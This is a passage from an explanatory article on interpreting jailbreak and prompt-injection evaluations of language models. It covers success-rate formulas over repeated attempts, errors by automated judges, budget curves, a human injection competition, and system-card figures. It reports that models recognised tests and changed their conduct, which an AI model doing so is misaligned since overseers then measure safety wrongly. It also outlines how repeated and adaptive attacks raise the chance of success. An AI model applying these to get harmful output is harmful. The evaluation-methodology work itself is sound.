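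- **The model repeats itself.** Many evaluations make the model choose its most probable token every time, so resending a prompt returns the same answer. Deployed chatbots usually sample their tokens, and Beyer and colleagues warn that a model that looks safe under the fixed setting may still produce harmful answers in use.

The safest figure to ask for is the number of successful attempts for each request. If k of m recorded answers to a request were harmful, the chance that n of them chosen at random include a harmful one is 1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *All you need to break LLMs* uses this formula to compare attacks at smaller numbers of attempts. For a request with three harmful answers among 512, it gives 6% for 10 attempts and 48% for 100. The formula doesn't suit attacks that adapt to earlier answers, because their attempts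 are not interchangeable.

### Who judged the answers

In *All you need to break LLMs*, human review cut Inpainting's success rate against Circuit Breakers from 36.7% to 11.7%, so the automated judge had overstated it by 213%. This is the largest error the human study reports. It comes from one attack-model pair labelled by one person, so it isn't a typical correction factor.

Judge errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as successes do. If an attack never worked but the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, the attack would appear to succeed on 40% of requests when given 512 attempts at each. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 100, the attack would appear to succeed on over 99%.

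To correct for this, someone reads a random sample of the flagged answers and works out the precision q, the share that really are harmful. If the judge flagged K answers to a request, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

and the corrected success rate is the average of this over all requests, counting zero for those with no flagged answers. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 requests and finds that 30% of the flagged answers are harmful. The judge flagged answers to 40 of the requests, for a reported success rate of 40%.

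| Requests | Flagged answers per request | Chance that at least one is harmful | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 30% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 66% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 97% | 9.7 |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The corrected rate is about 22% if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge makes the same error on all the answers to a request, ten flagged answers are no stronger evidence than one, and the rate is closer to 40% × 0.3 = 12%. The correction also leaves out harmful answers that the judge missed.

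*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) shows how low an automated judge's precision can be. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, used StrongREJECT to pick out the answers that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By their counts, 1,437 (22%) were harmful, though the paper gives 78%, evidently because it swapped the two percentages. Their standard was lenient, since an answer that tried to help counted as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked.

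They then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of 2,746 of these answers. The judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't help much.

The "coin flip" in the title describes accuracy on answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the test set contains none of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. Accuracy over everything a model writes would be much higher. But a reported success rate counts only flagged answers, so accuracy on those is what matters here.

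Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. They suggest collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first, and using only requests that judges handle well. Keeping the best 41 requests raised average accuracy to 70%.

The choice of judge can also distort comparisons between attacks. In one test, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that the gap between them varied by attack and model, reaching about 25 points. They recommend checking around 100 answers by hand for any new attack or defence.

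The judge's false alarms make a model look weaker, so they are no reason to doubt a developer's low success rate. But they can make the positive control unreliable. If an attack seemed to work on the control mostly because the judge flagged nonsense, its failure on the target is uninformative. A low rate can also be wrong because the judge missed harmful answers. Schwinn and colleagues' study doesn't show how often that happens, because people labelled only flagged answers. An evaluator should also read a sample of the unflagged answers.

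### Curves instead of single numbers

As with image attacks, a reader needs the whole curve of attack success rate against budget, because a rate that is still rising at the last point understates what an attacker with a larger budget could do. The budget can be measured in attempts, but computation is a fairer measure, as the comparison of GCG and PAIR shows. That computation should include any training of the attacker model.

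A curve that flattens is harder to interpret. *All you need to break LLMs* plots success against the number of prompts for several attacks. IHO was close to its ceiling after 100 prompts, and by then it had achieved more than any other attack did in its first 500. GCG and PAIR levelled off much lower. Someone who had seen only PAIR's curve might have mistaken its plateau for the limit of the model's vulnerability.

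A plateau shows that continuing the same attack probably won't help. The model may have few jailbreaks left, or the search may keep returning to the same ideas. Restarting the attack several times and running a different kind of attack can help distinguish these explanations. A plateau near 100% may also come from the judge's false alarms, which push every curve upwards if the attack runs long enough.

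For a reasoning model, the evaluator should draw this curve at several reasoning settings. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning made o1 models more robust on mathematical tasks but not against automated requests for harmful help, so a result at the highest setting is weak evidence about lower ones. An adaptive attack should be allowed to adapt to each setting.

*The Attacker Moves Second* shows that a loose comparison can mislead. It describes a public competition in which people tried to inject instructions into AI agents. Participants attacked Gemini-2.5 Flash in two settings, one with no thinking budget listed and one with a budget of 16,000 tokens. The table gives the share of submissions that worked in five challenges with no added defence.

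| Challenge | Gemini-2.5 Flash | Gemini-2.5 Flash with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, first pair | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Office tasks, second pair | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Messaging tasks, first pair | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| Messaging tasks, second pair | 28.8% | 10.7% |
| Travel tasks | 2.9% | 12.8% |

The table doesn't settle whether thinking helps. Thinking seems to help in two challenges and hurt in three, but the success rates depend heavily on who submitted which prompts. In the first messaging challenge, participants also attacked the model behind PromptGuard, a detector that can only block prompts. Their submissions succeeded 23.8% of the time with the detector and 9.3% without it. Such a detector can hardly make an attack easier, so the two sets of submissions must have differed. This may be partly because the competition rewarded shorter prompts, which encouraged people to resubmit variations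 of a prompt that already worked.

### People and automated attacks

The competition, which had over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, also allowed a comparison between people and the automated search attack. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, with up to 800 queries each. In each of the 29, at least one participant succeeded.

This is good evidence that the search missed some successful attacks, so its plateau was not the model's limit. It is weaker evidence that people are better attackers, because up to about 500 people tried each scenario while the search had one run. If each of 400 people had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time.

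Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. These scenarios all tested prompt injection, so the gap between people and the search may differ for jailbreaks.

A low attack success rate under automated attacks alone is incomplete evidence that a reasoning model is robust. The claim is stronger if skilled people also tried to break the model, knew how the defence worked, and had some reason to persist.

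### What developers publish

Developers report their own tests in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model, but they differ in what they disclose. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on prompt-injection benchmarks, but not how attackers' success changed over repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates. OpenAI's original GPT-5 card mentioned more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outsiders, but those figures don't show what the testing found.

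Relative claims are common, but they don't show whether a model is robust enough. A halved attack success rate could mean a drop from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. According to the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model performed as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported. Anthropic ran its agent tests without its production safeguards, so these results measure the model alone. The summary also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in those tests.

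A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from the card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from automated behaviour audits, Anthropic's reviewers judged that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect what it did. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. These audits covered the models' general conduct, so the share may differ in attack tests. But if a model recognised attack tests and refused more often in them, the reported attack success rate would be too low.

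### One figure, question by question

According to Digital Applied's (2026) account of the Claude Fable 5 card, adaptive prompt-injection attacks on the model as a coding agent had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario.

The attacks were adaptive, which makes them a much better test than a fixed list of attacks. A reader should check the card to see whether Fable's safeguards were on, whether the attacker could see the model's reasoning, and how much reasoning the model did.

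**Budget and attempts.** Two hundred attempts is a reasonable budget, since the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. The most important question is whether 0.41% is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the average chance per attempt is roughly one in 49,000. If it is the share of attempts that worked, an attacker who makes 200 attempts at each scenario could break up to 1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰ = 56% of them. The actual figure could be much lower, because the successes may all come from a few easy scenarios.

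The number of scenarios can help decide between these readings. One success in 241 scenarios is 0.41%, and even a single success in fewer scenarios would give a higher percentage. If the test had fewer than about 240 scenarios, the figure can't be a simple share of scenarios.

Opus 4.8 is the nearest thing to a positive control, but how good a control it is depends on whether the figures count attempts or scenarios. If they count attempts, the attack could have broken up to 98% of scenarios on Opus 4.8, which would show that it can work. If they count scenarios, the attack failed on nearly 98% of them even on this older model, so its failure on Fable 5 may be due to a weak attack.

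Prompt injection is easier to judge than a jailbreak, because a program can check whether the agent carried out the injected action. These checks are imperfect, and the competition organisers needed human judges for some disputed submissions.

Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from an outside company, Gray Swan. The outside test is useful support, but ranking first also only shows how the model compares with others. Together, these results support the claim that Fable 5 resists this kind of attack better than Opus 4.8. A customer who needs to know how often a persistent attacker would succeed can't rely on the 0.41% figure until the card is clear about what it counts.
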